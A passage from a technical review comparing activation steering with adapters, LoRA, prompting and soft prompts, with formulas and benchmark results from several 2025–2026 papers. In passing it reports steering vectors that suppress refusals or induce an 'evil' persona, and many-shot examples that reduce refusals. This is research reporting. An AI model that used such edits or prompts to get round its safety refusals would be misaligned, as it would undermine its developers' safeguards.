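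| LoRA | BAx | The input to the matrix | h + sΔh |
| Prefix tuning | Average of the prefix's values | The input to the attention layer | (1 − λ)h + λΔh |

Here f is a non-linear function and s is a fixed scale. A constant steering vector v would fit as a fourth row, with Δh equal to v for every input. He and colleagues used their account to recombine parts of existing methods, for example by giving an adapter the same input as LoRA. The resulting method matched full fine-tuning on all four benchmarks they used. They also found that which activation they modified made a large difference to performance.

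If PEFT already works by changing activations, editing activations isn't enough to distinguish steering from PEFT. We can still compare where each edit acts and what information it can use.

### What a weight change does inside an MLP

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues ask where a steering edit would have to go to reproduce fine-tuning. They start from the gated MLP, the kind that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use:

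MLP(h) = D(σ(Gh) ⊙ Uh)

G, U and D are weight matrices, σ is a simple non-linear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first factor acts as a gate that scales each entry of Uh. Let m be the vector inside the outer brackets, so the output is Dm.

Suppose that steering adds a small Δh to the MLP's input. To first order, which means ignoring products of small changes, the output changes by

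D[σ′(Gh) ⊙ Uh ⊙ GΔh + σ(Gh) ⊙ UΔh]

where σ′ is the slope of σ. Fine-tuning instead changes the matrices by ΔG, ΔU and ΔD, and the output changes by

D[σ′(Gh) ⊙ Uh ⊙ ΔGh + σ(Gh) ⊙ ΔUh] + ΔDm

The bracketed parts have the same structure, with ΔGh in place of GΔh and ΔUh in place of UΔh. The last term, ΔDm, comes from changing the MLP's final matrix, and steering at the input has no corresponding term.

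Suppose each quantity is a single number, with h = 2, G = 1, U = 3 and D = 1, and σ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The output is 2 × 6 = 12. Adding 0.1 to h gives 2.1 × 6.3 = 13.23, and so does fine-tuning G to 1.05 and U to 3.15. The first-order formula predicts 13.2. If fine-tuning also raises D to 1.1, the extra term adds about 1.2. The approximation is worse for a large push. Adding 1 to h gives 27, while the formula predicts 24. Adila and colleagues therefore describe their result as local and warn that it may fail for large edits.

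Even for small edits, the match is looser than it appears from the formulas. To reproduce the bracketed part term by term, one Δh would have to satisfy both GΔh = ΔGh and UΔh = ΔUh. Each of these vectors usually has several times as many numbers as Δh, so in general no such Δh exists. Since ΔGh changes with h, the edit would also have to change from token to token. The expansion therefore shows which parts of a weight change an edit at a given place could at best approximate, but it doesn't turn a fine-tuned model into a steering vector.

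### Editing after the whole layer

Adding the edit to the MLP's output solves the problem of the missing term, because any change fine-tuning makes to the three matrices shifts that output by some vector, which steering could add instead. But fine-tuning also changes attention, whose output enters the residual stream separately. In a small Llama model that Adila and colleagues examined, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the whole layer's output. They therefore apply their edit after the layer has added both the attention and MLP outputs to the stream, and call this "post-block" steering.

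To reason about this position, they define an ideal edit, the activation in the fine-tuned model minus the activation in the original:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

Adding δ reproduces the fine-tuned activation exactly. Computing δ requires the fine-tuned model, so δ has no practical use, but it provides a target for judging simpler edits.

Adding a constant vector v to the MLP's output has the same effect as adding it to the stream after the layer, because the model adds the MLP's output to the stream anyway. The position matters once the edit depends on the activation, because an edit after the MLP can depend only on the MLP's output, while an edit after the layer can depend on the full stream. In the extreme case where D is zero, the MLP's output is zero for every input, so an edit after the MLP must be constant too.

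Reading the full stream also has a cost, since the edit receives the MLP's output mixed with everything else. Let X hold the MLP's outputs for a set of inputs, Y the rest of the stream, and P the matrix of a linear edit that reads X. The best matrix A that reads the sum X + Y instead has a relative error of

min ‖A(X + Y) − PX‖² / ‖PX‖² = Σᵢ wᵢ sin²θᵢ

The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and the angles θᵢ measure how differently PX and X + Y arrange the inputs relative to one another. The angles and the error are small if both place the same inputs close together, but the error approaches 100% if the arrangements are unrelated. The claim that editing after the layer is more expressive therefore depends on the MLP not rearranging the inputs too much.

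### Functions that only one method can express

The mixing of the stream and the MLP's output also explains why weight changes and activation edits are not interchangeable. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a toy layer that computes x + F(x), where x is the incoming stream and F is the MLP. If x is a single number and F is ReLU, then F(1) = 1 and F(−1) = 0, so the layer outputs 2 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1.

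| Change to the layer | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 |
| Constant vector c | 2 + c | −1 + c |
| Fine-tuning: multiply F(x) by a | 1 + a | −1 |
| Linear steering: multiply the sum by k | 2k | −k |
| Both | k(1 + a) | −k |

Fine-tuning the MLP changes its output but leaves x as it is, while linear steering acts on their sum. Suppose x is 1 for one input and −1 for another, and the MLP outputs 1 and 0 respectively. Let fine-tuning multiply the MLP's output by a, and let steering multiply the sum by k. Only fine-tuning can then produce 3 and −1 (with a = 2), and only steering can produce 4 and −2 (with k = 2). Producing 1 and 1 requires both, with a = −2 and k = −1.

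The example restricts each method heavily. Real fine-tuning can also change the inside of F, attention and all the other layers. In a real model, x and F(x) often point in different directions, so steering can distinguish them, although Adila and colleagues expect that this would take very large coefficients. The example proves that, at a single layer, neither method can reproduce everything the other does. Experiments would have to show whether this limits a whole model.

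### How close the trained edits came

The edit that Adila and colleagues tested has the form

h becomes h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where W₁ and W₂ project down to r numbers and back up, as in an adapter, and φ is either a non-linear function or nothing at all. They trained it after every layer, which at rank 8 takes about 0.04% as many parameters as the model has. LoRA received roughly ten times as many, because it did much worse with fewer. They also trained one constant vector per layer, the version that the identity turns into biases.

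The experiments used six benchmarks: three on common-sense reasoning and science (BoolQ, Winogrande and ARC-Challenge), two on mathematics (GSM8K and AQuA), and one on long nested lists of operations (ListOps). The numbers below are average differences from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | Their edit | LoRA | ReFT | Constant vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.2 | −2.2 | −6.5 | −2.6 |
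| Gemma 3 1B | −0.7 | −1.7 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −0.9 | +0.8 | −4.7 | −3.4 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA scored 0.1 points higher than full fine-tuning on average, while the constant vectors scored 1.7 points lower and ReFT 2.8 points lower. On this model, the new edit beat full fine-tuning on BoolQ, Winogrande and ListOps but scored 0.6 points lower on GSM8K.

Comparing the first and last columns gives the most direct evidence of how much input dependence helps. Both edits act after every layer and minimise the same loss. Letting the edit vary with the activation gained between 2.4 and 4.0 points, though it also required more parameters. Much of the gain on Qwen came from ListOps, where constant vectors trailed full fine-tuning by 11.8 points and the variable edit trailed it by 3.1.

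The paper's results table does not support its abstract's claim that the edit consistently outperforms LoRA. LoRA is 1.7 points ahead on Qwen 3 4B. On Gemma, LoRA's deficit comes entirely from ListOps, where it averaged 12.2 points below full fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points across five runs. On the other five tasks, LoRA averaged 0.4 points above full fine-tuning, while the edit averaged 0.7 points below it. The edit's advantage on Llama 3.2 1B is spread across more tasks. Overall, the edit seems to come close to LoRA's accuracy, and sometimes exceed it, with far fewer parameters.

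The size of the gap to full fine-tuning is also uncertain. The preprint of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives 0.2% to 0.9%, while the abstract on the ICML 2026 website gives 0.4% to 1.5%. Both ranges are small, but the preprint compares averages over five runs with a single run of full fine-tuning, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

ReFT may have been at a disadvantage. Adila and colleagues applied it at every layer to match their own method, but still edited only some of the prompt tokens, as ReFT normally does. They acknowledge that their results do not fully separate the effect of editing after the layer from the effect of editing every layer.

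Two further experiments used tasks without a single right answer. For instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 52,000 pairs of instructions and replies, and a language-model judge compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-corrected win rate was 11.49% with full fine-tuning, 11.34% with the non-linear version of the paper's edit, 10.96% with ReFT at every layer and 10.52% with the better of two LoRAs. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.5, so the experiment can't rank these methods.

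The result from reinforcement learning is clearer. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 10.2% of the test problems before training, 81.5% after training with LoRA and 84.7% with the non-linear edit. The spread across three runs was 0.7 points or less for both methods. The linear version of the edit reached 84.3%, so most of the benefit did not require non-linearity. These results cover only one model and one dataset.

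### Training weights and activations together

At first, training LoRA and an activation edit together hardly helped, though it should if weight changes and activation edits can express different functions. Early in training, both receive their updates from the same errors. In the Llama model, the strongest directions of these updates were nearly identical, so LoRA and the activation edit were learning the same thing.

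Adila and colleagues prevented this by forcing the edit to write only in directions at right angles to those that LoRA uses. If the columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span LoRA's output directions, they replace W₂ with

(I − VVᵀ)W₂

which removes from W₂ everything that lies in those directions. The two shifts then became almost unrelated, and the edit kept a substantial size.

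Across three models with three tasks each, the combination scored highest in three of the nine cases, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, tied for first in two and came behind another method in four. The reported gain of up to 3.8% appears to come from BoolQ with Llama 3.2 1B, where the combination scored 88.5 and LoRA at rank 8 scored 84.7. LoRA at rank 16, whose parameter count is closer to that of the combination, scored 88.4. The theoretical point about the toy layer holds, but these results give little evidence that either method was limited by the functions it could not represent.

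### Steering, or an adapter under another name

The edit behind these results is hard to distinguish from an established PEFT method. He et al. write the adapters of Houlsby et al. with the same formula, including the two projections and the optional function between them. They also describe a variant by Pfeiffer et al. that places one adapter per layer, after the MLP's output has joined the residual stream. Adila et al. derive very nearly the same position for their edit. They call it a "bottleneck adapter", but in their review of earlier work they classify Houlsby et al.'s adapters as weight-space methods, even though those adapters also leave the original weights frozen.

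Ostermann and colleagues describe steering as intervening on activations "without parameter updates", which leaves unclear whether adapters count as steering. If the phrase means that the original parameters stay the same, adapters qualify. If it rules out training any parameters, it excludes ReFT, which they count as steering.

Another possible test, whether the change can be merged into the existing weights, doesn't match what people mean by steering. A constant vector applied at every token can be merged, and so can LoRA. An adapter after the layer can't in general, because it also rescales the part of the residual stream that no weight matrix acts on. The test would therefore group the simplest steering vector with LoRA and separate it from more elaborate steering edits.

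Another possible way to separate steering from PEFT is by how the edit is obtained. A difference in means comes from comparing activations and never uses the fine-tuning loss, whereas adapters and ReFT are trained on that loss. This distinction is clear and matches the history of the field, but it puts vectors of identical form in different categories. The trained vectors of Xu and colleagues would count as PEFT, clearly related to BitFit, while their difference in means would count as steering. CLAS would be partly both, because its direction comes from a probe and its strength from training.

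A trained module that reads the activation at every layer is better called an adapter. It has the formula, training data and loss of a PEFT method, and it does not depend on a direction that a person has identified. ReFT's main version is closer to steering because it edits only a few perpendicular directions at selected tokens, but these restrictions are all that distinguish it from an adapter. Relaxing them one at a time leads to the edit of Adila and colleagues, with no clear point at which steering ends.

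Adila and colleagues found that trained, input-dependent activation edits nearly match full fine-tuning. They did not test vectors computed as a difference in means, so a company that makes its formality vector that way cannot count on the same performance.

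## Whether a prompt can do what steering does

An instruction such as "Reply in formal English" also changes activations, because attention carries its effect to later tokens. Prompting and steering therefore act on the same vectors, and researchers have tried to reproduce each with the other. Trained edits to activations can closely copy the effect of a simple instruction. A 2026 proof shows that almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered activation exactly, but a prompt may still come close or lead to the same reply.

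### The shift an instruction causes

To measure what an instruction does, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compare two runs of a model on the same reply. Suppose that the company's model, given the instruction, has answered "We regret the delay to your parcel". They would run the model on this answer twice, once after the prompt with the instruction and once after the prompt without it, and subtract the activations. For the i-th token of the answer at some layer, the shift is

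Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

Adding Δᵢ to the plain prompt's activation gives exactly the instructed prompt's activation, so every prompt is equivalent to some activation edit. This is true by definition and has no practical use by itself, because computing Δᵢ requires the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte look for a simpler rule that produces nearly the same shifts.

A constant steering vector would be such a rule only if every Δᵢ had the same direction and the same length. The lengths clearly differ. When Llama 3.2 3B follows an instruction to be sycophantic, the shift at layer 16 is large for some tokens and close to zero for others. It tends to be large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery. Other traits and models showed similar patterns.

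The shift at any layer includes what earlier layers contributed, so Heyman and Vandeputte also isolated what each layer adds by attending to the instruction. Layers that add a lot alternate with layers that add almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that Chen and colleagues had already chosen for steering was either the last layer with a large contribution or the one right after it. This may explain why searches so often settle on a middle layer, since most of the shift that an instruction would cause is in place by then.

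### An edit trained to imitate the instruction

Since the strong shifts follow a pattern, a model's own activations might be enough to predict them. Heyman and Vandeputte's edit, which they call Prompt Steering Replacement, is

h becomes h + α ReLU(w·h + b) v

where v is a direction, w is a vector that reads the current activation, and b is a number. The formula is close to that of CLAS, the method of Hsu and colleagues, but training sets the direction as well as the strength. Where w·h + b is negative, the strength is zero and the edit leaves the token exactly as it was. Suppose that v = (1, 0, 0), w = (0, 1, 0), b = −1 and α = 1. The activation (0.5, 2, 1) then becomes (1.5, 2, 1), while (0.5, 0.5, 1) stays the same.

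For each personality trait, the training data came from 20 questions and five instructions to show the trait. The model wrote ten replies to each pairing of question and instruction, and a filter removed replies that a language-model judge found incoherent or lacking the trait. Training ran the edited model without the instruction and adjusted v, w and b to minimise the squared difference between its activations and those the instruction had produced, at the edited layer and all later ones. During training, α was the judge's score for the reply, so w and b only had to learn where to apply the edit. Afterwards, the user can set α freely. Because the filter kept only replies on which the instruction had worked, the edit could work better than the instruction it imitates.

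The table gives trait scores averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with α set so that the replies were as coherent as those from prompting. All the edits except the difference in means were trained to imitate activations.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
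| Varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Letting the steering strength vary raised scores by 9 to 25 points when only one layer was edited. When every layer was edited, constant vectors did almost as well as varying ones, and did better on one model. The uneven strength that Heyman and Vandeputte observed in prompting therefore helps a single-layer edit, but steering can be as effective as prompting without it.

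Their measurements of how closely each edit copied the instruction's effect suggest a reason. They divided the size of the edit's error by the size of the instruction's own shift, so 0 means a perfect copy and 1 means no better than leaving the model alone. Single-layer edits scored above 1 at the layer where they acted but below 1 in later layers. The rest of the network apparently reshapes a crude edit into something more like the effect of an instruction. The varying edit, applied at every layer, was the best copy. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, it was closer to the instruction from layer 10 onwards than paraphrases of the instruction were.

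Even a copy this close does not show how the instruction works at each layer. The two edits applied at every layer produced similar activations in many layers with quite different vectors, because training adjusts all the vectors together.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards hundreds of concepts, allows a comparison with LoRA. Its scores run from 0 to 2 and combine how well a reply includes the concept, how fluent it is and how well it answers the question. Heyman and Vandeputte took the scores for prompting and LoRA from earlier papers.

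| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA, standard training | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| LoRA, best published variant | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The gains over prompting came from including the concept more strongly, but the answers got somewhat worse. On the smaller model, the concept score rose from 0.72 to 1.06 while relevance to the question fell from 1.76 to 1.43. Some of the edit's advantage may also come from AxBench's training replies, which a stronger language model wrote.

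Instructions about format were harder to copy. On IFEval, which includes instructions such as writing without commas, four models followed the written instruction 62% to 86% of the time. A version of the every-layer edit trained on the ordinary next-token loss came within four points of prompting or slightly exceeded it on three models, but trailed by 14 points on Gemma 2 9B. For several types of instruction, training to imitate the activations made hardly any progress, which suggests that one direction per layer cannot represent them. Part of the gap comes from instructions that contain a number, such as "include two sections", because a single fixed edit cannot take the number as input. Without these instructions, the edit beat prompting on three of the four models.

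Using both methods worked better than using either alone. Adding the single-layer edit to the written instruction raised accuracy from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3-mini and from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral 7B, but lowered coherence by 2 and 6 points respectively. The company can use an instruction and a vector together if it can accept some loss of coherence.

### Examples as vectors and as weight changes

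Researchers can also extract and reuse an effect of the examples in a prompt. A function vector is a direction computed from a model's activations on prompts that contain examples of a task. Adding it to the model's activations on a prompt without the examples makes the model perform the task. Heyman and Vandeputte describe a related method by Liu and colleagues, which builds steering vectors from the activations at the last tokens of in-context examples.

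Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, instead express the effect of a context as a change of weights. Let u be the vector that attention passes to the MLP at some token when the context is absent, let u + δ be the vector when it is present, and let W be the MLP's first matrix. Then

W(u + δ) = (W + Wδuᵀ / ‖u‖²) u

The left side applies the original matrix to the input with context, and the right side applies a changed matrix to the input without context. The sides are equal because uᵀu is ‖u‖². The change is a column times a row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA. For example, if W leaves vectors unchanged, u = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 2), then the added matrix has a 2 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. It turns u into (0, 2), so W plus this matrix turns u into (1, 2), which is u + δ.

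This identity is weaker evidence about learning than it may appear. The same added matrix turns (0, 1) into (0, 0), so it changes nothing for a token with that input. Each token generally needs its own added matrix, whereas a LoRA must use the same matrix for every token. The identity also holds for any context, including one from which the model learns nothing. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to more realistic transformer blocks but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

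### Examples and steering as changes in belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) compares how steering and examples in the prompt each change a model's answers. It treats the model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am answering as a psychopath", and answered accordingly. In Bayesian statistics, belief starts from a prior and changes with evidence. If P is the probability of the concept, its odds are P/(1 − P), and the logarithm of the odds is the sum of a term for the prior and a term for the evidence.

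Each example that fits the concept counts as evidence for it. Earlier work had found that further examples add less and less, so Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence from N examples grow as Nᵖ, with p below 1. For steering they assume that the model represents the concept along a direction d. If a logistic probe can read the belief from the activation, then adding αd changes the log odds by an amount proportional to α, whatever the input is. They therefore interpret steering as a change to the prior. Together these steps give

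log(P / (1 − P)) = b + kα + γNᵖ

where b is the model's initial log odds and α is the steering strength. Four numbers, b, k, γ and p, have to be fitted to the model's behaviour.

Suppose that b = −4, k = 2, γ = 1 and p = 0.5. Without steering, nine examples bring the log odds to −1, a probability of 27%. Steering with strength 1 raises this to 73%. Without examples, the same steering raises the probability only from 2% to 12%. The probability reaches 50% with 16 examples without steering, 4 at strength 1, and 36 at strength −1.

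The equation leads to three predictions. The probability should follow an S-shaped curve as Nᵖ grows, and another as the steering strength grows. Examples and steering should also add up on the log-odds scale, so that a small change in either can flip the model's behaviour when it is already near 50%. The number of examples at which this happens should be

N* = [−(b + kα) / γ]^(1/p)

To test this, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say certain statements, after giving it up to 128 example questions and answers that all fitted one persona. The five personas included psychopathy, narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. They steered the model with difference-in-means vectors at 33 strengths and averaged the results over 100 random sets of examples for each combination. They then fitted the equation to the results at some strengths and used it to predict the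 results at the others. Across the five personas, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, and the predicted and actual turning points N* had a correlation of 0.97.

| Test | Correlation on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 |
| Personas the model already tends to adopt | 0.87 |
| Sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 |

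The 70-billion-parameter model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona, but the same equation described its behavior. These correlations are a lenient test because the data are averages that mostly rise smoothly, and most held-out strengths lie between strengths used for fitting. The good predictions of turning points are more informative, although their correlation was lower for Qwen, at 0.91.

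The equation also fits only within a limited range. At large steering strengths, answers moved towards an even split between "yes" and "no", even with many examples in the prompt. For some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The experiments measured one-word answers, or one of three labels in the sentiment task, so they don't show whether the equation would describe the tone of a whole reply.

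Within this range, the results support additivity more than they support the interpretation as prior and evidence, because the equation would make the same predictions if steering counted as extra evidence that is the same for every input. For the company, this means that some number of examples can give a particular answer the same probability as a given steering strength does.

### The proof that no prompt matches a steered activation

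Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, dispute that examples and steering are equivalent inside the model. They prove that, with probability 1 for weights that started from a random draw, no text prompt leads to the same activation as steering does. For a difference in means added at every token, the proof has six steps.

1. Text consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the possible prompts are countable. With a limited context length they are even finite in number. At any layer they reach only separate points in a continuous space of vectors.
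2. For a fixed prompt, the activation is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. This requires a suitable non-linear function in the MLP. GELU, which many models use, qualifies, but ReLU does not.
3. A difference in means is a combination of activations, so the steering vector is also a real-analytic function of the weights.
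4. Take one prompt with steering and a different prompt without it, and let g be the squared distance between an activation from each. A real-analytic function like g is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing in it.
5. Mishra and colleagues construct weights by hand for which g is greater than zero. This rules out the case in which g is always zero, so for randomly drawn weights the two activations almost surely differ.
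6. Nikolaou and colleagues had shown that different prompts almost surely lead to different activations, and that training for a finite number of steps preserves this. Mishra and colleagues extend the same reasoning to steered activations in trained models.

There are countably many pairs of prompts, and the sum of countably many zero probabilities is zero. A further theorem shows that even if someone deliberately chooses a vector to produce a match at one token, the activations at the next token almost surely differ.

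The construction of weights in step 5 assumes that the prompts used to compute the steering vector vary in length, and that no position has the same token in every positive prompt or in every negative prompt. Prompts for chat models violate the second condition as stated, because they all start with the same template tokens. This is probably harmless. For example, when two prompts end in different tokens, the construction fails only if all the positive examples end in one of those tokens and all the negative examples end in the other.

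Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using ten test prompts for each of two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusals and one that induced an "evil" persona. Their main algorithm, SipIt, recovers a prompt from its activations. It searches the vocabulary for a token that gives the right activation at the first position, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When the researchers instead picked the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model gave its ordinary response.

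SipIt's failure at the first token is weak evidence that no prompt can do what steering does. Without steering, the activation there depends only on that token, so it has at most as many possible values as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and almost no shift would produce one of them. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original.

In a second test, with longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples before a request that the model would normally refuse. Each example showed a similar request and a compliant answer. They then compared the activations for the request and its steered response with those that steering produced. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the activations were closest without any examples and moved further away as examples were added. Yet with 32 or 64 examples the model refused less often, as it does under steering.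 The examples therefore seem to reduce refusal in a different way. However, 64 examples also change the activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, and the total distance includes all of them. Measuring the change along the steering direction would have been a better test of whether the two methods share a mechanism.

### What the proof leaves open

Most of the result follows from the first step. Prompts reach only a countable set of points, and one of these points moved by an arbitrary vector would almost never land on another. Mishra and colleagues' theorem for random steering vectors also applies to vectors a billionth of the usual length, which would not change a word of the reply. The lack of an exact match therefore cannot explain why steering works. Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown that different prompts do not match one another exactly either. "Reply formally" and "Please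 reply formally" produce different activations, but nobody would conclude that one cannot substitute for the other.

It would be more informative to measure how close a steered state is to one that a prompt can produce, but Mishra and colleagues leave this to future work. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the distance depends on the edit. When they edited every layer, the activations were closer to those from an instruction than the activations from a paraphrase of it were, so a steered state can lie very near one that a prompt produces. When they edited only one layer, the activations at that layer were much further away.

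The proof also doesn't cover the text that the model writes. Many different activations lead to the same next token, since the model only has to give that token the highest score. When Mishra and colleagues told the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to copy out a steered response, it wrote the same words, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. Copying is a trivial way to match an output, but it shows that equal text does not require equal activations. Their summary that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour is therefore stronger than what they prove.

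The argument from probability zero also doesn't strictly apply on real computers, because they store activations with limited precision and two slightly different vectors can round to the same numbers. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this for quantised models, which use especially low precision. In their tests, a 4-bit version of Llama gave similar results to the original.

Their dispute with Bigelow and colleagues is therefore narrower than it seems. Steering and examples can shift the probability of an answer in interchangeable amounts while leaving the model in different internal states, so the two papers' evidence doesn't conflict on this point.

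Mishra and colleagues are right to warn against treating success with steering as evidence about prompts, but the warning would hold even without the theorem, because a steering experiment tests no prompts. If a vector makes the company's model insult a customer, the company learns that the model can produce insults when someone edits its activations. It would have to test prompts separately to learn whether a customer could provoke insults by typing.

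### Soft prompts as the boundary case

Soft prompts can use any vectors, not just the embeddings of real tokens. They therefore form a continuum, so the counting argument no longer works, and Mishra and colleagues say that their claim does not extend to them. As a rough guide, a soft prompt of n vectors of dimension d has nd adjustable numbers, and matching the steered activations at T tokens requires satisfying Td conditions. A soft prompt may be able to match the activations at one token, but a short one cannot in general match them across a long text.

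In preliminary experiments, Mishra and colleagues trained prefixes of 1 to 15 vectors for individual prompts, and none reproduced the steered responses. In the example they show, replacing the trained vectors with the nearest real tokens brought back the model's usual refusal.

Another restriction of prefix tuning is that the prefix takes a share of a head's attention but leaves the rest divided among the other tokens in the same proportions. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to "parcel" and 30% to "late". If a prefix takes 20%, these fall to 48% and 24%, so "parcel" still gets twice as much as "late". No prefix can change this ratio within that layer. The prefix can only change the head's output, which may then affect attention in later layers. A steering vector added before the layer can change the ratio directly. It shifts the query by some vector a, which adds a·kⱼ to the score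 of each token j, and this amount varies because tokens have different keys kⱼ.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a restriction of this general kind for a transformer with one layer, under some assumptions about its weights. It constructs a dataset of two examples that no soft prompt of any length can make the model reproduce. The examples share a token, and the output that a soft prompt produces for this token in one example restricts the outputs it can produce for it in the other. Fine-tuning does not have this limit. The paper also extends its analysis to models with several layers.

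*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from Bayesian theory. It describes a pretrained network as a predictor that infers from its input which of its training tasks it is performing. A prompt supplies evidence about the task, but for some new tasks no prompt is enough and only changing the weights will help. These limits also apply to written prompts, because a written prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors are the embeddings of real tokens.

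## How local a steering change is

The company wants more formal replies and no other change. Steering seems well suited to this because it can add just one short vector at one layer. Ostermann and colleagues name local change as one of its main advantages. But a small edit inside the network can still have wide effects on what the model writes.

### Location, coverage and specificity

People use "local" in three senses. It can describe an edit's location (which layers and activations the software changes), its coverage (which inputs and tokens it acts on), or its specificity (how far it changes the intended behaviour while leaving others alone).

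A steering change made at a single layer can still affect many inputs and alter behavior other than the one intended. Suppose the company adds its formality vector after layer 15 of a 32-layer model, at every token. This affects every answer, including replies to customers who only asked about opening hours, and later layers can turn the shift into changes unrelated to tone. Conversely, a model fine-tuned to react to one trigger phrase may have new weights in every layer and still answer almost every message as before.

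Even a single location mixes useful and harmful effects. When a matrix W multiplies an activation x, the result is

Wx = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where Wᵢ is the i-th column of W. Raising xᵢ adds more of that column, and Feng and colleagues argue that different columns favour different output tokens. They tested this on one attention head in Llama 2 7B Chat, using yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. The model answered 70.5% correctly without an edit, and 73.7% when an established steering method edited the head's 128 numbers together. Editing a single number gave 74.5%, while editing some of the others lowered accuracy. They tried about 32 numbers, so the best one may owe part of its lead to chance. The test also measured only the target task. It shows that a narrower edit can work better, but it leaves open what happens to other behaviours.

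### Measuring what steering costs

Researchers measure the specificity of a steering vector by comparing the change in the target behaviour with the side effects at the same strength. A low side-effect score alone doesn't show specificity, because a vector applied at strength zero has no side effects. The results hold only for the side effects that researchers choose to test.

An early test found that steering barely affected a model's performance on general knowledge questions. Panickssery and colleagues took ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark and reduced each question to two options. They steered Llama 2 13B Chat at layer 14 with strengths of 1 and −1, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct option. This probability varied somewhat, but steering had no significant effect on it. However, the strengths were moderate, and picking between two options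 is much easier than writing a long answer.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested Contrastive Activation Addition more strictly, on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and the same seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had used. For each behaviour, Raj first chose the layer where steering had the largest effect. Among nine strengths from −2 to 2, Raj then chose the one with the largest gain that also satisfied

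minₖ Lₖ(α) ≥ −ε

Here ε is the permitted loss, and Lₖ(α) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues). If no nonzero strength qualified, the strength stayed at zero. Raj then fixed every setting and repeated the tests on new questions. There were 56 cases, with two steering directions for each behaviour.

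| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that passed on new questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 points on new ones. Most vectors that failed at the 1-point limit did so because they lowered benchmark scores too much. Of the 24 vectors, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only 9 kept the loss within the limit.

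Part of this is statistical, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes 4% of 1,500 answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Overall accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval still extends to a drop of about one point. A vector that does no harm on average could therefore fail the 1-point test.

Steering did more harm outside the three benchmarks. With the strengths chosen at the 3-point limit, accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%. Raj used only 64 mathematics problems, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is more reliable than any single result. Mathematics may have been hit harder because each problem requires several written steps, any of which can go wrong, while the three benchmarks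 only require the model to compare given options. This is a reason for the company to test its vector on whole replies.

Raj also tested random directions of the same size as the steering vectors. These had almost no effect on the target behaviours, even when Raj adjusted them to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. The steering vectors therefore change the target behaviours far more than random directions do for the same amount of disruption, but they still disrupt predictions on unrelated prompts.

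### Preference and utility

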